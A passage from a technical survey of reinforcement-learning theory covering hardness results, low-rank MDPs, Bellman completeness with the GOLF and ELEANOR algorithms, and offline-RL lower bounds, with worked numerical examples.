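where D is the number of variables that still differ from the solution and r is a constant. Along the best path, l rises by one whenever D falls by one, so this expression is also the optimal value of every state. D is linear in the solution, so the value is a polynomial of degree r in the solution's entries. It is therefore linear in at most 2vʳ features, one for each product of up to r entries.

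Kane and colleagues set H = vʳ. A learner that hasn't found the solution then receives a reward at the last step with probability at most about v^(r−r²). With 100 variables and r = 3, there are two million features, and the probability is one in a trillion. As r increases, this probability falls much faster than the number of features grows, so for any polynomial time limit, some r ensures that the learner almost certainly sees no reward unless it solves the formula. A fast learner could therefore be used to solve formulas quickly, by running it on a simulator that always gives a reward of 0 at the last step. A learner with unlimited computing time doesn't face this obstacle, because the environment's features depend on the formula. To get from three actions to two, the proof splits each choice into two binary choices.

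Kane and colleagues rule out running times up to about d^(log d/log log d) under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT, the general version of the formula problem, takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) strengthens this to an exponential lower bound for three actions. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* studies the case where only the values of a restricted set of policies are linear. It proves NP-hardness for a set of greedy policies. For softmax policies, which are more likely to choose actions that look better, it proves a lower bound exponential in the number of features under the same exponential-time assumption.

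### Solvable problems outside the framework

Bilinear classes don't include every problem that a learner can solve with polynomially many samples, and Du and colleagues name two exceptions. One is linear Q* with deterministic transitions and rewards, where the efficient algorithm relies on exact returns rather than a bilinear form for the average Bellman errors. The other is Q* state-action aggregation, where the designer can sort all state-action pairs into a small number of groups that each share one Q* value. Jin and colleagues' Bellman eluder dimension, a related measure from the same year, doesn't cover either problem. Du and colleagues left a framework that includes both to future work.

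### Low-rank environments: deriving the rank

In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities factor into two vectors with d entries each:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ*(s, a) · μ*(s′)

The learner knows neither φ* nor μ*. For example, a robot might move among ten rooms and see camera images that always reveal which room it is in. The ten entries of φ*(s, a) are the probabilities that each room comes next, and the ten entries of μ*(s′) are the probabilities that each room produces the image s′. The rank is at most 10, however many images there are. An environment with a few hidden states, where each observation reveals the current one, is called a block MDP.

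Low-rank MDPs are much more general than block MDPs. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) constructs rank-2 environments, with any number of states, that a block MDP can represent only with as many hidden states as observed ones. Even if observations need not reveal the hidden state, the number of hidden states required can be exponentially larger than the rank, because a hidden-state model is built from probabilities, which cannot be negative, whereas the entries of φ* and μ* can.

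The bound on the Bellman rank follows from the factorization. Let x(g) be the average of φ*(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) over episodes of g's policy. The probability that this policy reaches state s at step h is x(g) · μ*(s), because the last transition into s has probability φ*(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) · μ*(s). Let e_f(s) be the Bellman error of f in state s for the action that f recommends. Then

Eₕ(g, f) = Σₛ (x(g) · μ*(s)) e_f(s) = x(g) · Σₛ μ*(s) e_f(s)

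The sum on the right is a d-dimensional vector that depends only on f, so the matrix has rank at most d. At the first step the rank is at most 1, because all policies start from the same distribution of states. The argument makes no assumption about f, so the bound holds for every value class.

The factorization also gives the learner a value class. For any function V of the next state, the expected value of V(s′) is φ*(s, a) · Σ μ*(s′)V(s′), which is linear in φ*, so Q* is the expected reward plus a linear function of φ*. If the learner knows the rewards and has a finite list Φ of candidate feature maps that contains φ*, F can be the set of all functions r + φ · θ with φ in Φ. According to Modi and colleagues, OLIVE then needs about d³KH⁵·log|Φ|/ε² episodes, and the learner does not need a class of candidates for μ*.

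Such a list is necessary, as an example from Agarwal and colleagues shows. They consider M starting states with two actions each, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one. The rank is 2 because there are only two possible next states, but the learner must find the right action separately for each starting state. For any learner that runs at most M/2 episodes, there is an environment of this kind in which, with probability at least 1/8, the learner does at least 1/8 worse than the best policy.

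One could also concatenate all the candidate feature maps and use an algorithm for known features. With d = 10 and a million candidates, the combined map has ten million entries, and a typical bound for known features grows with the cube of that number. Modi and colleagues explain that bounds logarithmic in |Φ| instead contain a power of K, the number of actions, because no algorithm can have a bound that is only logarithmic in both K and the length of such a map.

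### Learning the features with and without a model

FLAMBE, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, is model-based. It needs Φ and a second class Υ that contains μ*. It repeats three steps:

1. Collect transitions with the current exploratory policy.
2. Find the pair (φ, μ) under which all the transitions so far are most likely.
3. Plan in the resulting model to find policies that reach feature directions not yet well covered, and mix them into the next exploratory policy.

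The learner explores without rewards and outputs a model that is accurate on the data that any policy generates, so a planner can use it for any reward function. It needs on the order of d⁷K⁹H²²·log(|Φ||Υ|)/ε¹⁰ episodes, a subroutine that solves the likelihood problem, and another that draws samples from a fitted model. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) later reduced the number of episodes for reward-free exploration with another model-based algorithm.

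The assumption about Υ is harder to satisfy than the one about Φ. In the robot example, a function in Φ has to identify the room in an image and predict which room comes next, while a function in Υ has to give the probability of every possible image, including its lighting and shadows. Modi and colleagues' algorithm, MOFFLE, does not need Υ. The expected next value of any function is linear in φ*, so MOFFLE searches for a feature map φ that can linearly predict the next values of many test functions v. It builds these test functions from Φ, so it needs no other class.

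The squared difference between φ(s, a) · w and the observed v(s′) includes the random variation of v(s′), which no feature map can predict, so even a good φ has a large error on a noisy test function. MOFFLE therefore subtracts the smallest squared error that any map in Φ achieves on the same v. Because Φ contains φ*, this smallest error is approximately the random variation. MOFFLE then chooses φ to minimise the largest corrected error over v, which is harder than solving an ordinary regression. A more practical version alternates between fitting φ to a short list of test functions and adding to the list the function on which φ does worst.

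MOFFLE also assumes reachability, meaning that for each hidden variable behind the transitions, some policy reaches it with probability at least η. Two later algorithms avoid this assumption. BRIEE, from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022), works for block MDPs, and it needed fewer samples than HOMER, an earlier block MDP algorithm, on benchmarks modelled on HOMER's own. VoX, from *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023), works for low-rank MDPs in general.

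VoX looks for d policies whose average feature vectors form a barycentric spanner, meaning that the average feature vector of any other policy is a combination of theirs with coefficients between −1 and 1. The probability of reaching a state is linear in the average feature vector. So if some policy reaches a state with probability p, the d policies' probabilities of reaching it add up to at least p, and at least one of them is at least p/d. The d policies therefore cover every state that can be reached. VoX works through the episode step by step, learning features for one step from data that its existing policies collect, then using them to find policies that cover later states. In practice the spanner is approximate, and VoX ignores states that are very hard to reach.

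The table compares the bounds listed by Modi et al. and Mhammedi et al. In it, log Φ means log|Φ|, and S is the number of hidden states in a block MDP. REP-UCB is a model-based successor to FLAMBE. The papers scale rewards differently, so the powers of H are only roughly comparable.

| Algorithm | Classes needed | Further assumption | Episodes | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | Φ | none | d³KH⁵ · log Φ / ε² | search through all value functions |
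| FLAMBE | Φ and Υ | none | d⁷K⁹H²² · log ΦΥ / ε¹⁰ | maximum likelihood, sampling |
| REP-UCB | Φ and Υ | none | d⁴K²H⁵ · log ΦΥ / ε² | maximum likelihood, sampling |
| MOFFLE | Φ | reachability η | d¹¹K¹⁴H⁷ · log Φ / min(ε²η, η⁵) | minimax feature fit |
| BRIEE | Φ | block MDP | S⁸K¹⁴H⁹ · log Φ / ε⁴ | minimax feature fit |
| VoX | Φ | none | d¹³K²H⁶ · (d + log Φ) / ε² | minimax feature fit |

OLIVE shows that dropping Υ need not increase the number of episodes. The increase appears only among algorithms that avoid searching the whole class. With d = H = 10 and a million candidates in each of Φ and Υ, the bound for VoX is about nine billion times the bound for REP-UCB. Both are upper bounds, so the gap may be due more to the proofs than to the difficulty of the problem. A realistic class of image models would also have far more than a million members, which would raise the REP-UCB bound but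 not the VoX bound.

Whether these algorithms are efficient depends on their subroutines. Steier describes polynomial-time algorithms with sample complexity polynomial in the rank and the horizon, but the guarantee for VoX, for instance, assumes that the learner can solve the minimax problem for its feature class. With neural networks, the learner can usually only approximate the solution. The same is true of the maximum likelihood problem in FLAMBE.

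Both sets of assumptions appear in work from 2026. The actor-critic algorithm in *Breaking the Computational Barrier* assumes candidate classes for both factors of the transition. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) studies low-rank problems with constraints as well as rewards, and it treats a feature class containing φ* as the standard assumption for model-free representation learning.

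## Function classes closed under the Bellman update

OLIVE tests a hypothesis's average Bellman error, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the two-step example from the start, let f agree with Q* except that f(x, left) is 0.5 instead of 0.6 and f(y, right) is 0.3 instead of 0.2. The best policy visits x and y equally often, so on its data f has second-step errors of −0.1 and 0.1, which average to 0. The squared errors average 0.01, so a test based on squares would detect them. Squaring also lets a learner pool data from many policies, since errors under one policy can't offset errors under another.

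The squared Bellman error is hard to estimate from ordinary data, so analyses usually assume Bellman completeness, meaning that the function class is closed under the Bellman update.

### Why the obvious loss is biased

From one transition (s, a, r, s′) and a candidate f, the learner can compute the target u = r + max f(s′, a′). Its average over next states is (Tf)(s, a). The obvious loss is the average of (f(s, a) − u)². To see what it measures, write f − u as (f − Tf) + (Tf − u). For a given state and action the second bracket averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes:

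E[(f(s, a) − u)²] = (f(s, a) − (Tf)(s, a))² + Var(u)

The first term is the squared Bellman error. The second is the variance of the target, caused by the randomness of the next state. This variance depends on f, so it distorts comparisons between candidates. Chen and Jiang (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that, even with infinite data, the loss wrongly penalizes functions whose values vary a lot across next states.

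In the example, Q* has no Bellman error. But after going left in s, its target is 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, and the variance of this target makes its total loss over the two steps 0.04. The targets of f are 0.5 and 0.3, with variance 0.01, and its squared errors at the second step add 0.01. Its total loss is 0.02, so a learner that minimizes this loss selects f over Q*.

A learner with a simulator can avoid this problem by double sampling. It draws two independent next states from the same state and action, computes the targets u₁ and u₂, and averages (f − u₁)(f − u₂). The two noise terms are independent, so the average is exactly the squared Bellman error. For Q* in the example, each factor is independently 0.2 or −0.2, and the product averages to zero. In a large environment, a learner without a simulator usually sees each state only once, so it gets one target per state and can't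 use this method.

### Subtracting the best fit

Without a second sample, the learner can estimate the variance by regression. Var(u) is the smallest loss that any function of s and a can reach when it predicts u, and Tf reaches it. So the learner fits the targets of f with every function g in a helper class G and subtracts the smallest loss. Writing L(g; f) for the average of (g(s, a) − u)² with targets from f, the corrected loss is

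L(f; f) − min L(g; f) over g in G

MOFFLE corrects for noise in the same way when it learns features. With plenty of data, the variance cancels and the corrected loss equals

‖f − Tf‖² − min ‖g − Tf‖² over g in G

where ‖·‖² is the mean square over the data. If G contains Tf, the second term is zero and the bias is gone. If it doesn't, the correction subtracts too much and f looks better than it is. In the worst case G equals F and f is the member of F closest to its own update. Its corrected loss is then zero, whatever its Bellman error.

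The correction is therefore valid for every candidate only if G contains Tf for every f in F. When G equals F, this condition is Bellman completeness. If the class has a separate set Fₕ for each step, Fₕ must contain the Bellman update of every function in Fₕ₊₁. In the example, if both classes consist of Q* and f and the data come from the best policy, the corrected losses are 0 for Q* and 0.01 for f, which are their true squared Bellman errors.

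Completeness implies realizability. Jamieson's *Linear Function Approximation* shows this by starting from the zero function after the last step and applying the Bellman update repeatedly. The first update gives Q* at the last step, each later update gives Q* one step earlier, and completeness keeps every result in the class.

### The GOLF algorithm

GOLF, from Jin and colleagues, combines the corrected loss with optimism:

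1. Start with all of F as the set of candidates.
2. Pick the candidate that predicts the highest reward from the starting state, and play its policy for one episode.
3. Add the transitions to the datasets, one per step of the episode, which hold the data of all earlier policies.
4. Keep every f in F whose summed squared loss, at each step, is within β of the best fit in G to the targets of f. Return to 2.

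The tolerance β is of order log(|F ∪ G|TH/δ), where T is the number of episodes. At the end, the learner outputs one of the policies it played, chosen at random.

Completeness lets the test reject candidates with large Bellman errors on the data. It ensures that G contains Tf, which fits the targets of such a candidate f much better than f does, so f fails the test. Without completeness, some wrong functions may pass, and optimism then favours those whose predicted values are too high. Keeping Q* doesn't require completeness. Because Q* = TQ*, a function in G can fit the targets of Q* better only by chance, and β allows for this.

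### The Bellman-Eluder dimension

A candidate that passes the test is accurate on data from earlier policies but may still be wrong on data from its own policy. The Bellman-Eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

A distribution ν over state-action pairs is ε-independent of distributions μ₁, …, μₙ if some f in F has average Bellman errors e₁, …, eₙ on them with e₁² + … + eₙ² ≤ ε², but an average error on ν that exceeds ε in absolute value. Such an f looks correct on all the old data and wrong on the new. The Bellman-Eluder dimension d is the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is ε′-independent of those before it, for a single ε′ ≥ ε, maximized over the H steps. The distributions are either those that the policies of F generate or single state-action pairs, whichever gives the smaller dimension.

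In the tree with one good leaf, a candidate value function that predicts a reward at an untried leaf has zero Bellman error at every wrong leaf the learner has tried. Each new leaf is therefore independent of the earlier ones, so with 20 binary choices the Bellman-Eluder dimension is about a million. By contrast, a problem of Bellman rank d has a Bellman-Eluder dimension of at most d, up to a logarithmic factor.

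If the total reward is at most 1, F contains Q* and G contains all updates of F, the regret of GOLF over T episodes is of order

H√(dTβ)

The proof starts from optimism, which bounds the loss in each episode by the chosen candidate's average Bellman errors on its own data, summed over the steps. Suppose that at a given step this error exceeds ε in N episodes. Because the candidate passed the test, the squares of its average errors under all earlier policies add up to at most about β. Each separate group of earlier distributions that the new one depends on contributes more than ε² to that sum, so there are at most about β/ε² such groups. By the definition of d, at least one of the N distributions depends on about N/d − 1 separate groups, so N is at most about d(β/ε² + 1). Adding up the errors of all sizes gives a total of order √(dβT) for each step, and summing over the H steps gives the bound.

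GOLF needs about dH²·log|F|/ε² episodes when F is complete. With d = H = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million functions, that is 1.4 million before constants and other logarithms. OLIVE's bound for the same numbers and four actions was 550 million. The comparison slightly favors GOLF, because OLIVE doesn't need completeness. The two bounds also use different versions of the Bellman error. GOLF tests a candidate on the action that the data-collecting policy took, so it doesn't have to play random actions. Even so, the improvement from d² to d is real and comes from reusing all the data. Jin and colleagues also prove that OLIVE learns any problem with a small Bellman-Eluder dimension from realizability alone, though it needs more episodes than GOLF.

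Bilinear classes and problems with low Bellman-Eluder dimension overlap, but neither group contains the other. The Bellman-Eluder dimension is small for some nonlinear value classes that the bilinear definition excludes, but it doesn't apply when the hypotheses are models, so it leaves out factored environments and other problems of low witness rank. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) later proved that GOLF also succeeds in environments with low coverability, where the Bellman-Eluder dimension can give a poor bound.

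GOLF shares OLIVE's computational problem. Its step 2 maximizes over a set with a complicated shape, which Jin and colleagues note cannot be done efficiently in general. According to *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, Tan and colleagues' 2025 actor-critic method for the same problems still needs a search of this kind.

### Why a larger class can be worse

Suppose a robot acts once in room A and once in room B, and its camera images show a lamp that is either on or off. The lamp stays the same for the whole episode, and the rewards and the robot's movements depend only on the room and the action. Let F contain every function of the room and the action alone. The Bellman update of any function in F also depends only on the room and the action, so F is complete.

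Suppose we add to the class a function g that gives every action in room B the value 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. If the actions in room A give no reward, the update of g is 1 in room A with the lamp on and 0 with it off. No function in the class distinguishes images of room A with the lamp on from those with it off, so the class is no longer complete, although it still contains Q*.

The corrected loss now fails. Consider the candidate that uses g in room B and the value 0.5 for every action in room A. If the lamp is on in half of the episodes, this candidate's squared Bellman error in room A is 0.25. But the best fit to its targets is the same constant, 0.5, whose loss is also 0.25. The corrected loss is 0, and the test in room A finds nothing wrong. (The test in room B can still reject g, by comparing it with the rewards there.)

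Adding the Bellman update of g to the functions for room A makes the class closed. In a longer episode, we may also have to add the update of that new function one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

Chen and Jiang point out that adding functions to a class can destroy completeness but never realizability, and Ke and colleagues call this a major drawback of linear Bellman completeness. Making a neural network wider therefore doesn't guarantee completeness. A wider network can represent more Bellman updates, but it also contains more functions whose updates it has to represent. The class of all functions is always complete, but with that class the learner has to estimate each state's value separately.

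Completeness can amount to having a correct model. Suppose a designer sorts the states into groups and F contains every function that is constant on each group. Chen and Jiang prove that F is complete exactly when any two states in a group have the same rewards and the same probability of moving to each group, for every action. The groups then form a small, accurate model of the environment. Realizability requires only that states in a group have equal Q* values, which is possible even if their rewards and transition probabilities differ.

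### What a model class supplies

Chen and Jiang showed in 2019 how to construct two function classes that satisfy completeness from a realizable model class M, without using any data. The value class F contains the optimal value function of each model in M. The helper class G contains the Bellman update of each function in F under each model in M, so it has at most |M|² members. Because M contains the true model, G contains the true update of every function in F, even though the learner doesn't know which update that is.

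The logarithm of the class size at most doubles, since log|G| is at most 2·log|M|. For a million models, G has up to a trillion functions, so its natural logarithm is at most 27.6, compared with 13.8 for the model class. Chen and Jiang used this construction to prove that a realizable model class is enough to learn from a fixed dataset with good coverage. The same two classes satisfy the assumptions of GOLF, so a learner with a model class can explore with this value-based algorithm.

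Building G to contain the Bellman updates is less attractive when the value class F is much smaller than the model class M. Even if G contains only the updates of functions in F, each function has one update per model, so log|G| could be as large as log|F| + log|M|. A designer could instead guess a smaller helper class, but it might miss some of the updates.

Completeness also does not make exploration easy. The value class of the secret-path family is complete, but its Bellman-Eluder dimension is exponential, because the value function for each wrong path has a Bellman error only on data from that path. GOLF would therefore try the paths roughly one by one.

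### The linear case

The best-studied complete classes are linear. There are d known features φ(s, a), and F contains all functions φ(s, a) · θ. Linear Bellman completeness means that the expected rewards are linear in the features and that for every θ there is a θ′ with

φ(s, a) · θ′ = E[ max φ(s′, a′) · θ ]

where the maximum is over next actions a′. In a linear MDP, which is a low-rank MDP with known features and linear rewards, the expected value of every function of the next state is linear in the features. Completeness demands this only for functions of the form on the right. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, prove that completeness is strictly weaker. They also show that it neither implies nor follows from the assumption that the value function of every policy is linear.

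Their algorithm, ELEANOR, settled the statistical question. Let 𝓘 be the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between the update of a linear function and the nearest linear function. With d features at each step, the regret over T episodes is of order

dH√T + √d · H𝓘T

up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that this is the best possible. Under exact completeness 𝓘 is 0 and only the first term remains. Otherwise the learner keeps losing about √d · H𝓘 per episode, which is 0.04 for 16 features, 10 steps and 𝓘 = 0.001.

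ELEANOR can explore under completeness with only polynomially many episodes, so Jamieson's teaching that exploration also requires the linear MDP assumption is too strong as a claim about the number of episodes. It is closer to the truth about computation. The standard method for linear MDPs adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions whose features the data cover poorly. The sum is no longer linear in the features, and completeness only constrains the updates of linear functions. ELEANOR instead shifts the parameter vector at each step within a confidence region, which keeps every value function linear. But it has to choose the shifts for all H steps together, since each one changes the regression targets of the step before, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve this nonconvex problem.

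### Efficient algorithms for special cases

Later in 2020, Zanette and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm, FRANCIS, for environments in which some policy reaches every direction in feature space. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) removed that condition with bonuses whose Bellman update is still linear. With A actions, its algorithm needs (HdA/ε)^O(A) episodes and a similar amount of time. This is polynomial for any fixed A but grows very quickly as A increases. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the expression is four million with two actions and 10⁴⁰ with ten, even with a constant of 1 in the exponent. ELEANOR's episode count doesn't depend on A, so the obstacle to handling many actions is computational.

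When transitions are deterministic, computationally efficient algorithms can handle many actions. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2025) gives the first such algorithm that allows random rewards without requiring a gap between the best and second-best actions. The algorithm explores by adding noise only in directions that the data don't yet cover. However, it relies on a subroutine that finds the state-action pair with the highest value of a linear function over the whole environment, which may itself be hard to compute.

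Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, need only the best action in a given state, which a learner with finitely many actions can find by trying them all. Their algorithm first explores, one step of the episode at a time:

1. It keeps a list of the feature directions it has found at the current step.
2. For each direction outside the list, it invents a reward equal to the feature vector's component in that direction, positive or negative, and plans for that reward with the policies it found for earlier steps.
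3. If the resulting policy often produces features outside the list, it stores the policy and adds a new direction. This can happen at most d times per step.

The invented reward is known and the transitions are deterministic, so the regression targets contain no noise. Least squares therefore recovers the Bellman update exactly in every direction the data cover, and no error passes from one step to the next. In a second phase, the learner estimates the real reward at each step by regression and plans with these estimates, again without noise. It never fits the sum of all future rewards, whose parameter vector can be very large even when the rewards themselves are small. Golowich and Moitra have to assume a bound on such vectors, which Mhammedi and colleagues consider restrictive.

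The number of episodes is polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, but large. Estimating the rewards alone takes on the order of d⁵H³/ε² episodes, which is 10 billion for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Actions | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEANOR | random | any number | no efficient way to run it |
| FRANCIS | random | any number | some policy reaches every feature direction |
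| Golowich and Moitra | random | a small constant | bounded value parameters |
| Wu and colleagues | deterministic | any number | search over all state-action pairs |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | deterministic | any number | search over actions only |

The general problem, with random transitions and many actions, was still open in July 2026, when Mhammedi and colleagues revised their paper. No efficient algorithm or proof of hardness was known. Exploration is the hard part, because fitting the value functions backwards takes polynomial time once the data cover every relevant direction. With random transitions, small gaps in coverage at one step can grow at the next. VoX can ignore states that are very hard to reach because its proof sends them to a terminal state in an imaginary copy of the environment, but that change can break linear Bellman completeness.

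## Learning from a fixed dataset

A hospital may hold years of treatment records but cannot let a program experiment on patients. Offline reinforcement learning studies what a learner can do with such records alone. The learner receives n transitions (s, a, r, s′), whose state-action pairs come from a data distribution μ, and must output a policy without playing any episodes. It doesn't have to explore, but it can't test its preferred hypothesis. Optimism worked for OLIVE and GOLF because acting on a wrong prediction produced an episode that refuted it. Offline, the data can't correct a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for an action missing from them.

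Most results concern discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1, where the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ).

### Concentrability

In the two-step example from the start, suppose the second-step samples in a dataset are 49% (x, left), 49% (y, right), 1% (x, right) and 1% (y, left). The best policy visits (x, left) and (y, right) half of the time each, so the ratio of its occupancy to the data distribution is at most 0.5/0.49, or about 1.02. The policy that goes right and then left always ends at (y, left), where its ratio is 1/0.01 = 100.

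The concentrability C of a dataset is the largest such ratio over all policies, steps and state-action pairs. Here it is 100, provided that the first-step data contain both actions often enough. "Full coverage" means that C is moderate, while "partial coverage" means only that the ratio of one good policy is moderate, like the 1.02 above. A policy's ratio limits how much larger an average error can be along that policy than on the data. If a function's squared Bellman error averages 0.001 on the data, it averages at most 0.00102 along the best policy but could reach 0.1 along the other policy.

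Some environments have no good dataset. In the tree with 20 binary choices and a million leaves, every distribution gives some leaf a probability of at most one in a million, so C is at least a million. An environment's coverability is the smallest C that any distribution could achieve.

### Fitted Q-iteration

The standard value-based method turns the problem into a series of regressions:

1. Start with any function f₀ in the value class F.
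2. For every transition in the dataset, compute the target r + γ max f₀(s′, a′).
3. Let f₁ be the function in F that predicts these targets from (s, a) with the smallest squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with f₁, f₂ and so on, then play the action with the highest value under the last function.

A deep Q-network that learns from stored data and updates its targets slowly does approximately the same thing. Chen and Jiang prove that if F is Bellman complete, the resulting policy loses at most a fraction ε of the largest possible total reward once n is of order

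C · log(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

With C = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a class of a million functions, this is about 170 million transitions, ignoring constant factors.

In the proof, completeness ensures that the average target, the Bellman update of the previous function, is in F, so each regression recovers it with a small squared error on the data. Concentrability then bounds the squared error along any policy by C times the squared error on the data. Errors from earlier rounds shrink by γ per round, so they add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one round, and acting on an imperfect value function adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Solving for n squares the product of these two factors, which gives the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ).

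### Full coverage without completeness

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that a class containing Q* and a dataset with small C are not enough by themselves. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved it with environments that contain only one real decision. In the start state, action 1 leads to a state W that pays about 3/8 per step forever. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden "planted" subset of a huge set of intermediate states. From an intermediate state, whatever the action, the process moves to X, Y or Z and stays there. X pays 1 per step and Y pays 0. The other numbers depend on which of two families the environment belongs to:

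| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X (otherwise Y) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z (otherwise Y) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average reward per step after action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The optimal action is therefore action 1 in family 1 and action 2 in family 2. Planted and unplanted states have the same value, because 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. So the choice of subset does not affect Q*, and two functions are enough to represent it in every environment in both families.

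Half of the samples start from intermediate states, planted or not, and the rest from the start state, W, X and Y. No sample starts from Z, which no policy can reach, and C is only 16. In both families, a sample from a random intermediate state leads to X with probability 1/8, to Z with probability 3/8 and to Y with probability 1/2. To tell the families apart, the learner needs samples that share an intermediate state. In one kind of match, a state is the destination of action 2 in one sample, which proves that it is planted, and the origin of another sample. In another kind, two samples start from the same state, and the probability that both lead to X is 1/32 in family 1 and 1/16 in family 2. Such matches are rare when there are many states.

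Foster and colleagues prove that a learner with fewer than about S^(1/3)/20 samples, where S is the number of states, loses a constant share of the achievable reward in some environment. If the states are black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, this threshold is more than 500 million samples. A learner that could interact with the environment would find the answer by playing action 2 a few dozen times.

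Fitted Q-iteration fails on these environments even with unlimited data. The function for family 1 gives every intermediate state a value of 1/4 per step. Updating it in an environment from family 2 gives 1/2 in planted states and 1/6 in unplanted ones, apart from discounting. The average is 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 1/6 = 1/4, so the regression returns the function it started from. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of planted states.

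The learner would do better with a smaller dataset that contained only states some policy can reach. Every intermediate state in it would then be planted, and the learner could identify the family from the outcomes. Foster and colleagues call the problem with the extra states over-coverage. They also prove a lower bound for data that come from actual policies, by stacking several layers of planted subsets so that the policies reach Z only with exponentially small probability. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially in C or 1/(1 − γ).

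Both results assume that the learner sees isolated transitions. Complete trajectories would solve the simple construction, since each would show a planted state together with its outcome, but they are not enough in general. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) proves that even the seemingly easier task of estimating the value of one given policy can require a number of samples exponential in the horizon, despite trajectories, good coverage and a class that contains that policy's value function. However, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that trajectories and good coverage are enough if the values of all policies are linear in known features.

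### Completeness with data on the best policy only

Real datasets rarely cover all policies, so practical methods try to compete only with policies that the data support. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that a complete class containing Q* is not enough for this. Their environments have three decision points:

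- In the start state, the actions u and v pay 1 with probability 1/2 or 1/2 + Δ. The better one leads to a random state in group B, and the other to a random state in group A.
- Every state in group A leads to state s_A and every state in group B to s_B, with no reward. The learner doesn't know which states belong to which group.
- In s_A, action z pays 0, and of the actions x and y one pays 1 and the other −2. In s_B, z pays 1, and x and y pay 0 and −2 in some order.

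An optimal player earns 1 at the last step in either branch, so all states in both groups have value 1. Q* varies only in which of u and v is better and which of x and y is harmful, so the class needs four functions. The class is complete because the Bellman update of any last-step candidate is 1 in every middle state, and updating that function in turn gives the first reward plus 1.

The data come from a policy that picks u and v equally often and always plays z at the end. They cover the best policy with a ratio of 2 but never include x or y. A learner that reaches s_A can't tell which of those two actions is worth 1 and which is worth −2. A guess earns −1/2 on average, so the learner should play z and earn 0. The wrong first action then lowers the return by 1 + Δ, although u and v differ by only Δ in Q*. This is because Q* assumes optimal play after the first action, and the learner can't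 work out the optimal action in s_A from these data.

There are two ways to find the better first action. The learner can compare the rewards of u and v, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or it can find a middle state that appears both after u or v and in a later sample that reveals its group. By the argument behind the birthday paradox, such a match takes about √S samples. The lower bound is of order

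min(√S, 1/Δ²) / ε

With a million states and Δ = 0.01, the minimum is 1,000, set by the number of states. With 10³⁰ states and the same Δ, it is 10,000, set by the gap, and it rises to 10¹⁵ as Δ shrinks to zero. In many other problems a tiny gap is harmless, because confusing two nearly equal actions loses almost no reward. When the data consist of trajectories, a similar bound holds, with 2ᴴ as an additional term in the minimum.

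Estimating Q* well is therefore only half of the task, and Liu and colleagues propose a measure of the other half. Let the data leave a set of plausible value functions, and consider every model M whose optimal value function is in that set. Write J_M(π) for the reward of policy π in M, and π_M for the best policy there. Their offline robust decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game in which the learner picks a distribution over policies to minimise, and an opponent picks M to maximise,

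E[J_M(π_M) − J_M(π)] − λ · max D(f, M)

The expectation is over the learner's choice of π, and the maximum is over the plausible functions f. D(f, M) is the squared average Bellman error of f in M on the states and actions that π_M visits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The learner's loss is at most the value of the game plus λ times the penalty for the true model. This penalty shrinks as the data grow if the data cover the best policy.

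Guarding against the worst case can lead to a different action from the usual rule, which takes the function with the lowest predicted optimum and plays its best action. Suppose one plausible function gives actions x and y the values 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The usual rule selects the second function and plays y, which loses 1 if the first function is correct. Guarding against the worst case means playing x, which loses at most 0.02.

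The coefficient is small when Q* has a large gap in every state, or when the objective includes a suitable penalty for departing from a reference policy. Under the first condition, if λ is well tuned, the number of samples grows like 1/(Δ²ε²), while the lower bound grows like 1/(Δ²ε). Liu and colleagues don't prove that their coefficient is a tight measure of difficulty. Solving the game exactly is also computationally hard.

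### When a correct value class is enough

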